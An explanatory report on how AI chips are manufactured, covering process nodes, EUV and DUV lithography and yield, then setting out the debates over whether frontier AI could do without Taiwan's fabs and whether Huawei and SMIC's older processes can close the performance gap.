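# Advanced chipmaking outside Taiwan and the performance gap between leading-edge and older fabs

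## How AI chips are made and what makes a fab advanced

An AI chip is a processor built for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon rents out access to one called Trainium. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of these chips, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. The main exception to TSMC's dominance is Huawei, a Chinese company whose Ascend chips made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025. US export controls restrict Huawei's access to TSMC, and it increasingly relies on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer.

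This concentration has led to disputes over whether frontier AI companies could do without Taiwan, and whether factories with older technology could compensate for lower-quality chips by making more of them. Both questions depend on how chips are made and what enables a factory to make the newest ones.

A fab is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A foundry is a company, such as TSMC, that runs fabs to make chips that other companies design.

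### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which went into volume production in 2026, is a useful example of how AI chips are made. Nvidia owns no fabs, so its engineers design the chip and send the design to TSMC for manufacture. The design is a layout of many billions of transistors (the microscopic switches that do the arithmetic) and the wires between them. Other designers work with TSMC through another company. Google sets the overall architecture of its TPU, but the American company Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains.

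TSMC then builds the circuit on a wafer, layer by layer. A generation of manufacturing technology is called a process, or node, and for Rubin TSMC uses one of its 3 nm processes. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites reports that volume production on 3 nm began early in the year. The finished wafer carries several dozen copies of the computing part of the chip, which a saw cuts into separate pieces called dies. A die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, roughly the size of a large postage stamp, because a patterning machine cannot expose a larger area at once. Designers get around this limit by joining dies. In Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, two dies of nearly the maximum size work as one GPU.

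A computing die needs memory close by. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI chips by stacking memory dies. Advanced packaging then places the computing dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections. TSMC's main version is called CoWoS, and Nvidia's February 2026 annual filing lists it as the packaging the company uses. Nvidia's Blackwell package holds eight stacks of HBM next to two computing dies. Buyers think of this whole package as "the chip," and a shortage of memory or packaging stops its production just as a shortage of wafers does.

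After testing, the packages go onto circuit boards, the boards into servers, and the servers into racks, most often of 72 GPUs each. The Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of this work, some of it abroad. Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth* describes a Wistron plant in Texas that makes AI boards for Nvidia. Nvidia counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries in the full supply chain for Rubin systems, and 150 partner companies in Taiwan alone. It also lists several smaller Taiwanese firms among its chip partners, including SPIL, which packages chips, and KYEC, which tests them. Moving wafer production out of Taiwan would therefore not be enough to move the production of AI chips.

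Cloud companies and AI developers install the racks in data centres. A leading chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and the data centre draws roughly twice the sum of its chips' ratings because cooling, networking and the rest of the server also need power. In a comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a wafer to a finished chip, not including installation in a rack.

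### Training, inference and the H100-equivalent

Once installed, AI chips are used for training and inference. Training builds a model by processing huge amounts of data and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Inference runs the finished model for users. Training a frontier model uses tens of thousands of chips on one job, and they must keep exchanging results, so a slow connection leaves all of them waiting. Inference is easier to divide because a company can run many copies of a model side by side. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model.

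Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* describes two stages of inference. In prefill, the chip processes the user's whole input in parallel, which requires a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This stage involves heavy memory traffic because the chip has to read the model's weights again for every new token.

To add up chips of different makes, analysts use the H100-equivalent, after the Nvidia chip of 2022 that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The definition in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is simple. Take the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divide by the same figure for the H100, and multiply by the number of chips:

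H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak operations per second ÷ H100's peak operations per second)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The count uses 8-bit numbers because they are common in inference and in training at the major laboratories. In its comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI used a slightly different measure that also weighs the number of bits in each operation, so the two sets of figures may not match exactly. A total can describe installed compute (the chips already in use) or new output (the chips added in a year), and a cut in supply stops only new output.

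The H100-equivalent is a convenient unit, but it leaves out a good deal, most clearly memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, even though it is essentially an H100 with better memory, 141 gigabytes instead of 80. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and the computing die, as 4.8 terabytes per second, against the H100's 3.35. If a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read all of them at most 48 times a second during decode and an H200 at most 69 times, a gain of over 40%.

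Peak performance figures also leave out networking and software. A chip runs below its peak while it waits for data from other chips, and this waiting tends to increase with the size of the cluster. Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference program alone can change real performance by more than a factor of ten on identical hardware. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* similarly warns customers that chips with impressive operation counts can have bottlenecks elsewhere.

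Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview page gives two growth figures for roughly the same year to 2026. Capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times, while capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that also includes memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6 times. The H100-equivalent is still the best common unit for comparing fabs and countries, but it measures theoretical performance and doesn't account for electricity use. A million H100-equivalents of old chips need far more power than a million of new ones.

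### What a process name measures

Process names such as "7 nm" and "3 nm" no longer refer to a physical length on the chip. Such a name would once have given the length of the transistor's gate in nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. According to *The Node Is Nonsense*, an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, most of the critical features of a 7 nm transistor are considerably larger than 7 nm, and the mismatch goes back about two decades.

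People in the industry are open about this. TSMC's Philip Wong compared the numbers to car model names in a talk that DV Hardware reported. In the abstract of a later talk, reproduced by the chip design software company Cadence, he called the old metric "all but obsolete" and argued that the benefits come from density. Sometimes a new name brings no change in dimensions. TechInsights reported in *Nanometer Nonsense* that the first chip TSMC sold as 4 nm had exactly the same critical dimensions as TSMC's 5 nm products. It found the same match between Samsung's 4 nm and 5 nm processes.

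Process names can exaggerate differences in transistor density. If the names were actual lengths, a 3 nm process would fit (7/3)², or about 5.4, times as many transistors into a given area as a 7 nm process. Epoch AI puts the TSMC process for Rubin at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, and SMIC's best process in mass production, which it labels 7 nm, at 113 million. The actual ratio is about 2, which is still a large gap.

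Transistor density, switching speed and energy per operation describe a manufacturing process better than its name does. Density determines how many arithmetic units fit on a die, and switching speed determines how many operations each unit completes per second. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or drains a tiny store of electric charge, using energy roughly proportional to C × V², where C is the capacitance (the size of the store) and V is the voltage. A newer process usually lowers both. Because the energy depends on the square of the voltage, a 10% cut in voltage saves about 19% of the energy.

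Energy efficiency now matters as much as density for AI, because a package can shed only so much heat and a data centre has only so much power. In *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development*, Zhang told Anton Shilov that each generation brings gains of about 30% in power efficiency, 20% in density and 15% in performance.

By these measures, the leading edge in late 2026 consists of the 3 nm and 2 nm classes, the newest in volume production. The older processes that matter for AI range from about 14 nm to 5 nm.

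### Printing the pattern: DUV, EUV and multipatterning

Lithography, the printing of patterns on the wafer, mostly determines how densely a process can pack transistors. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. A machine projects a reduced image of a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer, onto the film. Chemicals wash away part of the film, and etching carves the pattern into the material below. The fab repeats this for dozens of layers, each of which must line up with those beneath it to within a few nanometres.

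Light cannot draw a line much finer than its own wavelength allows. The standard formula for the smallest half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next, is

smallest half-pitch = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k depends on the details of the process but cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of them hold a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35 and puts the limit at about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with the lower NA of 0.33 in the standard model, their limit is about 10.

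That gain required difficult engineering. Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. It produces the light by using a laser to turn droplets of molten tin into plasma. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and one in an Intel fab weighs 165 tons. The United States and its allies do not allow the machines to be sold to China.

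A fab without EUV can still print finer patterns than a single DUV exposure permits by using multipatterning, which splits one dense layer into several sparser ones. This is like ruling lines two millimetres apart with a blunt pen, then shifting the ruler by one millimetre and ruling again between them, which makes the pattern twice as fine as the pen could draw in one pass. In another version, the fab grows a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, leaving two narrow lines in its place.

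Every extra pass takes time on expensive machines and adds etching and cleaning steps, each of which can introduce a defect. If the second set of lines is slightly misaligned, the gaps between lines alternate between too wide and too narrow. Leading-edge fabs also use multipatterning on some layers, but a fab with only DUV needs much more of it to reach the same density.

Sources disagree on how advanced a process DUV can support. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, a survey of the world's fabs, treats EUV as a requirement for any process at 5 nm or below. Epoch AI expects SMIC to reach the equivalent of 5 nm with DUV alone, though no further before the end of the decade, and with lower throughput and higher costs. The OECD's threshold seems to be a better guide to what is commercially sensible than to what is physically possible.

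### Yield, and why large dies punish a new process

Printing a fine pattern once is not enough. A fab has to do it over and over with almost no mistakes, and the measure of its success is yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Dust, a blocked hole or a broken wire can each ruin a die. Suppose such defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die with an area of A square centimetres then catches A × D defects on average, and probability theory gives the chance that it catches none:

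Y = exp(−A × D)

Yield falls exponentially with die area. The table applies the formula to a die of 8 square centimetres, which is near the maximum size and typical of a large AI chip, and to a die half that size. The last column is for a standard 300-millimetre wafer and ignores the incomplete dies at its edge.

| Defects per cm² | Die area | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 cm² | about 45% | about 40 |
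| 0.1 | 4 cm² | about 67% | about 118 |
| 0.5 | 8 cm² | about 2% | 1 or 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 cm² | about 14% | about 24 |

A fivefold rise in defects cuts the output of the smaller die by a factor of five and that of the larger one by a factor of nearly 25. A phone processor of about 1 square centimetre would still yield about 61% at the higher defect rate, so a fab could have a good business in phone chips on a process that is close to useless for full-sized AI dies. When a company announces that it has started "production" on a new process, we therefore learn little about AI chips unless we know the die size and the yield.

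The formula can underestimate yields. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than a random scatter would. Designers also build in spare parts. The full H100 die has 144 processing blocks, but Nvidia sells the chip with 132 of them switched on, so a defect in one block doesn't necessarily make the die unusable. Actual yields of large dies can therefore be much higher than those in the table. Larger dies still tend to have lower yields, however, and designers take this into account. Huawei's main chip of 2025 had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly from TSMC. For its successor, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 square millimetres, probably to improve yield, according to Epoch AI. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre (an illustrative rate, not a reported figure for SMIC), the change would raise the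 yield from under 4% to about 14%.

However, smaller dies hold fewer transistors, so matching a large chip takes more of them in one package. A fault in joining them can waste every good die and memory stack inside.

### Why a new fab takes years

The building for an advanced fab needs air almost free of dust, foundations that damp vibration, very pure water and an uninterrupted power supply. It also has to be big to pay for its equipment. The OECD puts the average capacity of a fab for advanced logic (processors made on processes below 20 nm) at 72,000 wafer starts per month, compared with 47,000 for older logic. Both figures are in units of the older 200-millimetre wafer, and 72,000 of those are equivalent in area to about 32,000 of the 300-millimetre wafers that advanced fabs use.

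The owner then has to fill the fab with machines, many of which come from only one or a few suppliers with long backlogs of orders. Converting an existing fab offers little help. The OECD found that memory fabs and advanced logic fabs are highly specialised and generally cannot make other types of chip.

The last stage, bringing the defect rate down, is the least visible and may be the hardest to speed up. Once the machines are in place, engineers have to adjust a recipe of many hundreds of steps until they all work together. They can inspect wafers along the way, but some faults appear only in the finished chip, months after the step that caused them. A company that already runs the same process elsewhere can copy most of the recipe, while a newcomer has to develop it.

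TSMC began building its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024, using a 4 nm process it already knew well from Taiwan. Its first fab in Japan, for much older processes, took less than three years. Epoch AI found that a leading AI chip is used to train frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after its release, so a fab can take nearly as long to build as a leading chip stays in use for frontier training. At the Arizona pace, a fab begun in December 2026 would reach volume production in the middle of 2030.

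## Can frontier AI do without Taiwan? The opposing views

A new fab takes years to reach volume production, so nobody in this debate thinks AI companies could replace Taiwan's output quickly. Participants disagree about how far losing that output would set AI back, whether plants elsewhere can grow large enough to matter, and whether war is the right risk to worry about.

### Taiwan as a single point of failure

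*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, treats Taiwan as a problem of national power. They think a country's economic strength may come to depend on how many AI chips it has, and they object to making those chips only in "one of the world's most volatile regions." They report that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in the next decade in double digits.

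Their more distinctive claim is that an invasion would hurt the West much more than China. They say China invests as much in its own chipmaking every year as the United States committed through the CHIPS Act, its 2022 subsidy law, so China would still have fabs after Western companies lost their supplier. China could then take a decisive lead in AI. They want governments to subsidise fabs at home and accept the higher cost, noting that the Manhattan Project spent heavily on enriching uranium as well as on designing the bomb.

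The argument is weakest in inferring that the side that loses more would fall behind. A blockade or invasion would leave installed compute running. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States and its allies have ten times China's installed compute and receive no new chips, while China doubles its stock every year. China would need about 3.3 years to catch up. If its stock grew by only 50% a year, it would need about 5.7 years. The argument is therefore much stronger for a long interruption than for a short one, and it depends heavily on what Chinese fabs can make.

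In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate the chance that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less will exist by 2043. They multiply the probabilities of several necessary conditions, one of which is that no war derails progress. For Taiwan, they use forecasts from six superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, whose median answer in 2021 was a 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. At a constant risk, that becomes 1 − 0.86³, or about 36%, over fifteen years. They settle on a 40% chance of severe war of any kind by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AI past that date. This gives a probability of 1 − 0.40 × 0.75, or 70%, that war doesn't derail progress.

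They call the 40% a subjective judgement and invite readers to substitute their own. One reason to do so is that the superforecasters were asked about any conflict with at least 100 deaths, a lower bar than an invasion.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' account of how output would be lost is more useful than the odds. They list thirteen scenarios, many of which don't involve bombing a fab. Taiwanese staff might refuse to work or sabotage the machines, suppliers might cut off gases and spare parts or disable software remotely, and China might keep the fabs running but send the chips to its own companies. They quote Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who said "Nobody can control TSMC by force" because the fabs need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. The scenarios differ in severity. In some, the existing fabs keep running and only investment in new ones stops, which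 would affect AI companies years later.

Chip designers would then turn to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect this to take years, because those fabs would have no free capacity and engineers have to rework a design for a different process and then raise its yield.

One critic thought their forecast put too much weight on a single company, arguing that Samsung was only about one generation behind TSMC and Intel about two. Samsung had announced 3 nm production first, though with poor yields by most reports, and Nvidia had recently used Samsung for GPUs. If this is right, AI developers could still get chips without TSMC, though with some delay and some loss of performance. The Nvidia example is weaker than it sounds, since the GPUs Samsung made were mainly for gaming and TSMC made Nvidia's data-centre chips.

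Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they had never thought transformative AI impossible without TSMC. They expected a delay of a few years, which matters a lot to a forecast with a deadline. They also argued that Samsung would be little help at any date, because in 2023 Nvidia could not have outbid Apple for Samsung's capacity, and by 2035 Nvidia might already be filling Samsung's fabs as well as TSMC's.

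This skips the years when AI companies can outbid phone makers but have not yet filled every advanced fab. The forecast's rough figures suggest there was once plenty of slack, with Nvidia's GPUs taking about 20,000 wafers in 2022, against perhaps 360,000 a year from Samsung's 5 nm lines. Nvidia's orders are many times larger now. But phone makers no longer come first either, and even Apple has gone short of chips, according to the technology newsletter Stratechery. The argument depends more on how much of that slack remains at Samsung and Intel, and at what quality, than on the odds of war.

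### Building enough elsewhere

The US government shares the pessimists' alarm about today's dependence on Taiwan but believes it can shrink within a few years. In January 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the World Economic Forum that Taiwan makes 97% of high-end chips and called this the biggest single threat to the world economy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan chip dominance biggest threat to world economy says Bessent*. Other estimates are nearer 90%, and the figure depends heavily on which chips count as high-end.

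Its main instrument is a trade agreement with Taiwan, signed the same month. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, a fact sheet on the deal, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan will guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit. The agreement also lets a Taiwanese company building a US fab import 2.5 times the capacity it plans to add, free of a planned chip tariff. Once the fab is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times the company's new US capacity.

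A company building a US fab planned for 20,000 wafers a month can import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction. After construction, it can import 30,000 duty-free and make 20,000 in the United States, which keeps the total at 50,000 and makes the American share 40%.

The US government's headline goal is also 40%, but officials and analysts have used the number to mean different things. *US, Taiwan reach trade deal with lower tariffs* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's objective was to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan has called a 40% shift of its capacity "impossible." The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) describes the goal as meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic fabs by the end of President Trump's term. This second goal is much easier because Taiwan's industry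 could keep growing at home while the United States reached it, but meeting it would still leave most of America's advanced chips coming from abroad. Taiwan's negotiator told Focus Taiwan that the $250 billion has no deadline.

TSMC's own target is lower. Its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and beyond will eventually be in Arizona, in what he called an "independent" manufacturing cluster. *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* (Tom's Hardware) puts the cluster's planned size at no less than 100,000 wafer starts per month, with no firm date.

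Arizona's 30% share of TSMC's most advanced wafers could cover a larger share of AI companies' needs, because phones and personal computers use those wafers too. If AI chips took half of TSMC's most advanced wafers and had priority for Arizona's, the Arizona fabs could supply up to 60% of what AI companies had been getting. This assumes that the site is finished and that Arizona could turn its wafers into finished chips without help from Taiwan.

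Wei himself doesn't suggest that Taiwan will soon be dispensable. In June 2026 he said its supply chain remained unmatched, as Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC chairman dismisses rival cluster pushes, says Taiwan's supply chain remains unmatched*. In October he told investors that TSMC would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language report on the call. Roughly 30% of the new plants will therefore be overseas, so output outside Taiwan can grow quickly and still be smaller than output in Taiwan.

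### Thompson's complaint about cautious investment

Ben Thompson, the analyst who writes Stratechery, accepts that China could destroy TSMC's fabs. But in *TSMC Risk* (January 2026), he argues that AI companies' dependence on TSMC is already hurting them, because TSMC has built too little capacity.

After a large increase in 2021, TSMC's annual capital spending stayed roughly flat, with declines in 2023 and 2024, just as the success of ChatGPT led cloud companies to build data centers rapidly. By late 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were telling investors that demand for computing exceeded what they could supply. Wei said his customers' customers had told him they already had power and that the bottleneck was silicon from TSMC.

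Thompson thinks TSMC behaved rationally. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are for buildings and machines, and these costs don't fall when orders do. TSMC takes the loss if it builds too much, but if it builds too little, cloud companies bear most of the loss, as revenue they never earn. He thinks pleading with TSMC won't change this, but a credible rival would, because TSMC would then risk losing customers for good. He wants the big buyers to pay whatever it takes to make Samsung or Intel viable, which would also reduce the danger of relying on Taiwan.

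That last point explains industry behavior that the other two camps struggle to account for. Taiwan News reports that US officials briefed executives from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm on the danger of a Chinese blockade, and that the industry largely kept its orders in Taiwan anyway. Companies rarely pay for insurance against a war that may never happen, though they might pay to end a shortage that is costing them money now.

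Events since January give Thompson mixed support. TSMC spent $41 billion on capital investment in 2025 and at first planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. By October it had raised the plan to $60 billion to $64 billion, about 51% more than in 2025 at the midpoint, and 张 reports Wei saying that TSMC had no wish to leave business to others. TSMC therefore sped up its investment before any rival had taken much business from it. The threat of a rival may have contributed, since Wei was also in talks over Terafab, a chip plant planned by Elon Musk, and insisted that TSMC would have to run any shared fab. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that suppliers saw TSMC as increasingly open about its bargaining power, which hardly suggests fear of competitors.

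The proposal itself has two gaps. First, Thompson expects a rival's spending to add to TSMC's, but rivals would order many of the same machines from the same few suppliers, so part of the money might only change who gets the machines first. Second, a chip shortage is easier to fix than dependence on Taiwan. TSMC can relieve the shortage by building more fabs in Taiwan, as it is doing, but AI companies would remain just as exposed to a war.

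### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan see the world's dependence on their fabs as protection. In the usual form of this "silicon shield" argument, which the Stimson Center sets out, the United States has a strong interest in the island's security because it needs Taiwanese chips.

In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (early 2025), Thompson argues that China has a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs TSMC's chips. US export controls have weakened that reason by pushing Chinese companies towards SMIC, while American AI has come to depend completely on TSMC. He would let Huawei and other Chinese companies buy from TSMC again, and buy Nvidia's best chips, but tighten the ban on selling chipmaking machines to China so that its own fabs fall behind. He would also have the United States subsidise production at Intel. He adds that if America alone seemed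 close to a decisive military advantage from AI, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without invading.

Thompson concedes that the plan would give China much better AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared selling advanced Nvidia chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. It is also doubtful that the deterrent would work. Chinese leaders would have to value chips highly enough to postpone what they describe as their greatest national interest. They would also have to trust a supply that Washington has already cut off once, under a policy openly meant to keep them dependent. They seem more likely to buy the chips and keep building their own fabs.

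Moving production to America strains the Taiwanese version of the silicon shield. The Stimson Center finds that Washington's push has damaged Taiwanese trust in the United States, though it hopes joint investment will bind the two countries more closely. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, agrees that TSMC's American plants could bind them, but he worries about the consequences. He thinks the investment may come to look like a bribe and could draw the United States into a war with a nuclear power over interests that do not justify one.

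Both of them need the Arizona plants to remain tied to Taiwan. If Arizona became as independent as Wei says it will, Americans would have less reason to defend the island. If it keeps relying on Taiwan for research and packaging, Americans keep that reason, but the chip supply still has a single point of failure. *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that David Feith, a former White House official, told a Taipei audience that Taiwan's role in AI was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future, but warned it against underinvesting in defence.

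### The facts in dispute

Nobody can settle the odds of an invasion or the motives of Chinese leaders, but much of the rest of the disagreement is factual. The most basic questions are how many leading-edge wafers fabs outside Taiwan produce, rather than the number companies have promised, and what share of that output AI companies could claim in an emergency.

Packaging may be a tighter limit than wafer production. Thompson notes that in early 2026, chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. If there were enough wafers outside Taiwan for 40% of the world's AI chips but enough packaging for only 10%, AI companies would get 10%.

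The quality of rival foundries, especially their yields on large AI dies, matters to every side. Thompson's own account of the industry supports Allyn-Feuer and Sanders on this point. He explains that one foundry cannot simply take over another's work, because transistor dimensions, chemicals and equipment settings differ at nearly every step. Even a good rival would need time to take on TSMC's customers.

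If computing capacity would otherwise have kept growing at Epoch AI's figure of 2.6 times a year, a year without new chips would leave developers with less than 40% of the compute they had expected, though they could still improve their algorithms. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast that an invasion would delay transformative AI by years only if it came before the world had built enough hardware for such AI. Nobody knows how much hardware is enough, but developers have far more in late 2026 than they had when that forecast appeared.

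## Are older fabs good enough for frontier AI? The opposing views

AI companies that lost access to TSMC's newest fabs would have to get more out of older processes, as Huawei already does with SMIC's 7 nm process. Huawei's results are therefore the best evidence on whether older fabs can support frontier AI. The results also matter to a dispute over which chips American companies may sell to China, and several of the people who interpret them have a stake in that dispute.

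### Huang's case: more chips and more electricity

Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, made the best-known case for older fabs in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jensen Huang* (April 2026). Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, suggested that China was stuck at 7 nm and could produce perhaps a tenth of the computing power that America had. Huang answered that AI work runs in parallel, so a country with plenty of electricity can "just gang up more chips, even if they're 7nm," connecting four or ten times as many.

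Huang treats chips and electricity as substitutes. American data centres are short of power, so their owners need chips that do a lot of work per watt. He said China has fully powered data centres standing empty, and where electricity is nearly free, an inefficient chip costs little to run. This is a good answer to the complaint that old chips waste energy, but China still needs enough chips to use that electricity. Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" in its record year, while Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025.

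He also thinks people overrate the manufacturing process. By his account, transistors improved by about 75% between Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, and Blackwell, while performance rose 50-fold. Better design, networking and software would then account for a factor of 50 ÷ 1.75, or about 29. The 50-fold gain can't be in raw arithmetic. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) collects specifications that put Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, at only 2.3 times the H100 in 16-bit operations. Nvidia can also combine good design with a new process, while Huawei has to rely on good design alone.

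Huang's stronger point is that developers trained most of the models of early 2026 on Hopper chips. On paper, two of Huawei's Ascend 950s, its main chip of 2026, match one H100. Huang was wrong to say that 7 nm chips "are essentially Hopper," since Nvidia's last 7 nm chip was the A100 of 2020, but his broader point holds. A laboratory with enough chips of Hopper's quality could have trained a frontier model quite recently.

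Patel also asked whether Nvidia might go back to using spare 7 nm capacity to relieve its shortage. Huang said no, because redesigning chips for an old process would cost more in research than anyone could afford. But he said he would use 7 nm "in a heartbeat" if the world were never going to get any more capacity. AI companies would face nearly that situation after losing Taiwan, so his answer suggests that Nvidia regards older fabs as a usable fallback. But the spare capacity Patel had in mind is TSMC's, so a war could take away much of it too.

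### Huawei's case: judge the whole system

Huawei doesn't deny that its chips are behind. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, told customers that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time." Xu (2025) explained in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that the company lacks access to advanced processes and has therefore concentrated on connecting more chips.

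In May 2026 Huawei's He Tingbo turned this strategy into a general theory, the "Tau Scaling Law." Tau is the time constant of a circuit, which engineers calculate as

τ = R × C

where R is the resistance of a wire or transistor and C is its capacitance. A signal takes longer to arrive when either is larger, and halving one of them halves the delay. He's argument is that shrinking transistors improved chips largely because it shortened such delays, so engineers who can't shrink transistors should attack the delays directly.

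Huawei (2026) describes four levels at which engineers can do this. They can reduce resistance and capacitance in the transistors and wires. They can stack circuits in layers, which Huawei calls LogicFolding, so that signals travel shorter distances. They can design software and chip together to avoid idle time, and they can give all the chips in a large system a common communication protocol. At the last two levels, tau loosely means any time lost to waiting.

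He's most important evidence on AI is her estimate, reported in Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines "τ Scaling" vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026), that moving data uses more than 80% of the energy in AI systems. If so, a new process that halved only the energy of the arithmetic would reduce the total by at most 10%. The estimate supports her emphasis on systems, but it also exposes a weakness in Huawei's approach. Splitting a job among many weak chips requires moving more data between them, which adds to the largest use of energy.

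In *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, the chip analyst Hutcheson (2026) found "little new" in the theory, and Nvidia's engineers work on the same delays. Huawei promises a density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process by 2031, but it counts transistors in stacked layers against the area of one layer. The transistors themselves would still be of an older class. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first folded AI chip in 2030, about two years after Nvidia starts stacking its own, denser dies.

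Xu's sales pitch shows how much Huawei relies on linking many chips together. He said that the Atlas 950, which links 8,192 Ascend chips, would have 6.7 times the computing power of the system Nvidia planned for late 2026. Nvidia's system has 72 GPUs, though Xu counted their 144 dies separately. The Atlas 950 therefore uses about 114 times as many chips, and by Huawei's own comparison one Nvidia GPU has the computing power of about 17 Ascend chips.

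### McGuire's comparison of the roadmaps

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also arrived at 17. He expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027, up from about five times when he wrote. He compared the chips on the roadmaps both companies had published that year by their total processing performance, a measure in US export rules of how much calculation a chip can do per second.

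McGuire then tested whether Huawei could make up the difference in quantity. In his most generous scenario, Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate he had found, and four million in 2027. Its total computing power still fell from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was improving its chips and making more of them. By his calculation, Huawei could multiply its production by a hundred and still not reach half of Nvidia's. His generous figure for 2025 is now Epoch AI's central estimate, so Huawei did better than he thought likely, but Epoch AI still puts it below 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026.

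The widening from five to seventeen times is less certain than the size of the overall gap. Part of it depends on the choice of measure. Blablová and Rahman's figures put Nvidia's best chip of 2025 at 3.3 times the performance of Huawei's in 16-bit operations. They also found that Chinese chips had been catching up since 2018, when the gap was about tenfold. The widening may not continue past 2027. Huawei plans to double its performance per chip with the Ascend 960 at the end of that year, and Epoch AI's range for the gap in 2028 is 9 to 18 times.

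McGuire stresses that the Ascend 950 scores lower under the export rules than its predecessor, the Ascend 910C, and takes this as a sign that SMIC is struggling. Epoch AI's explanation, that Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield, fits his reading. But a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse chip for AI. The 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, and if it has to process them at its 16-bit speed, the 950 is about a third faster on work that uses them.

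### Why the disadvantages multiply

Epoch AI argues that Huawei's disadvantages in density, packaging and memory multiply, so it can't treat them as separate problems. If each of Rubin's two computing dies is close to the maximum of 850 square millimetres, as in Blackwell, Rubin would have about 2.1 times the die area of the Ascend 950, whose two dies are about 400 square millimetres each. TSMC's process also has twice the transistor density, so Rubin would have about 4.2 times as many transistors.

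Epoch AI expects a gap of about 17.5 times in 2027, so another factor of about four must come from elsewhere, such as clock speed, power and the design of the arithmetic units. Huang is therefore right that the process explains only part of the gap. But an immature process also makes large dies expensive, and better packaging would let Huawei add dies only if it could make enough working ones.

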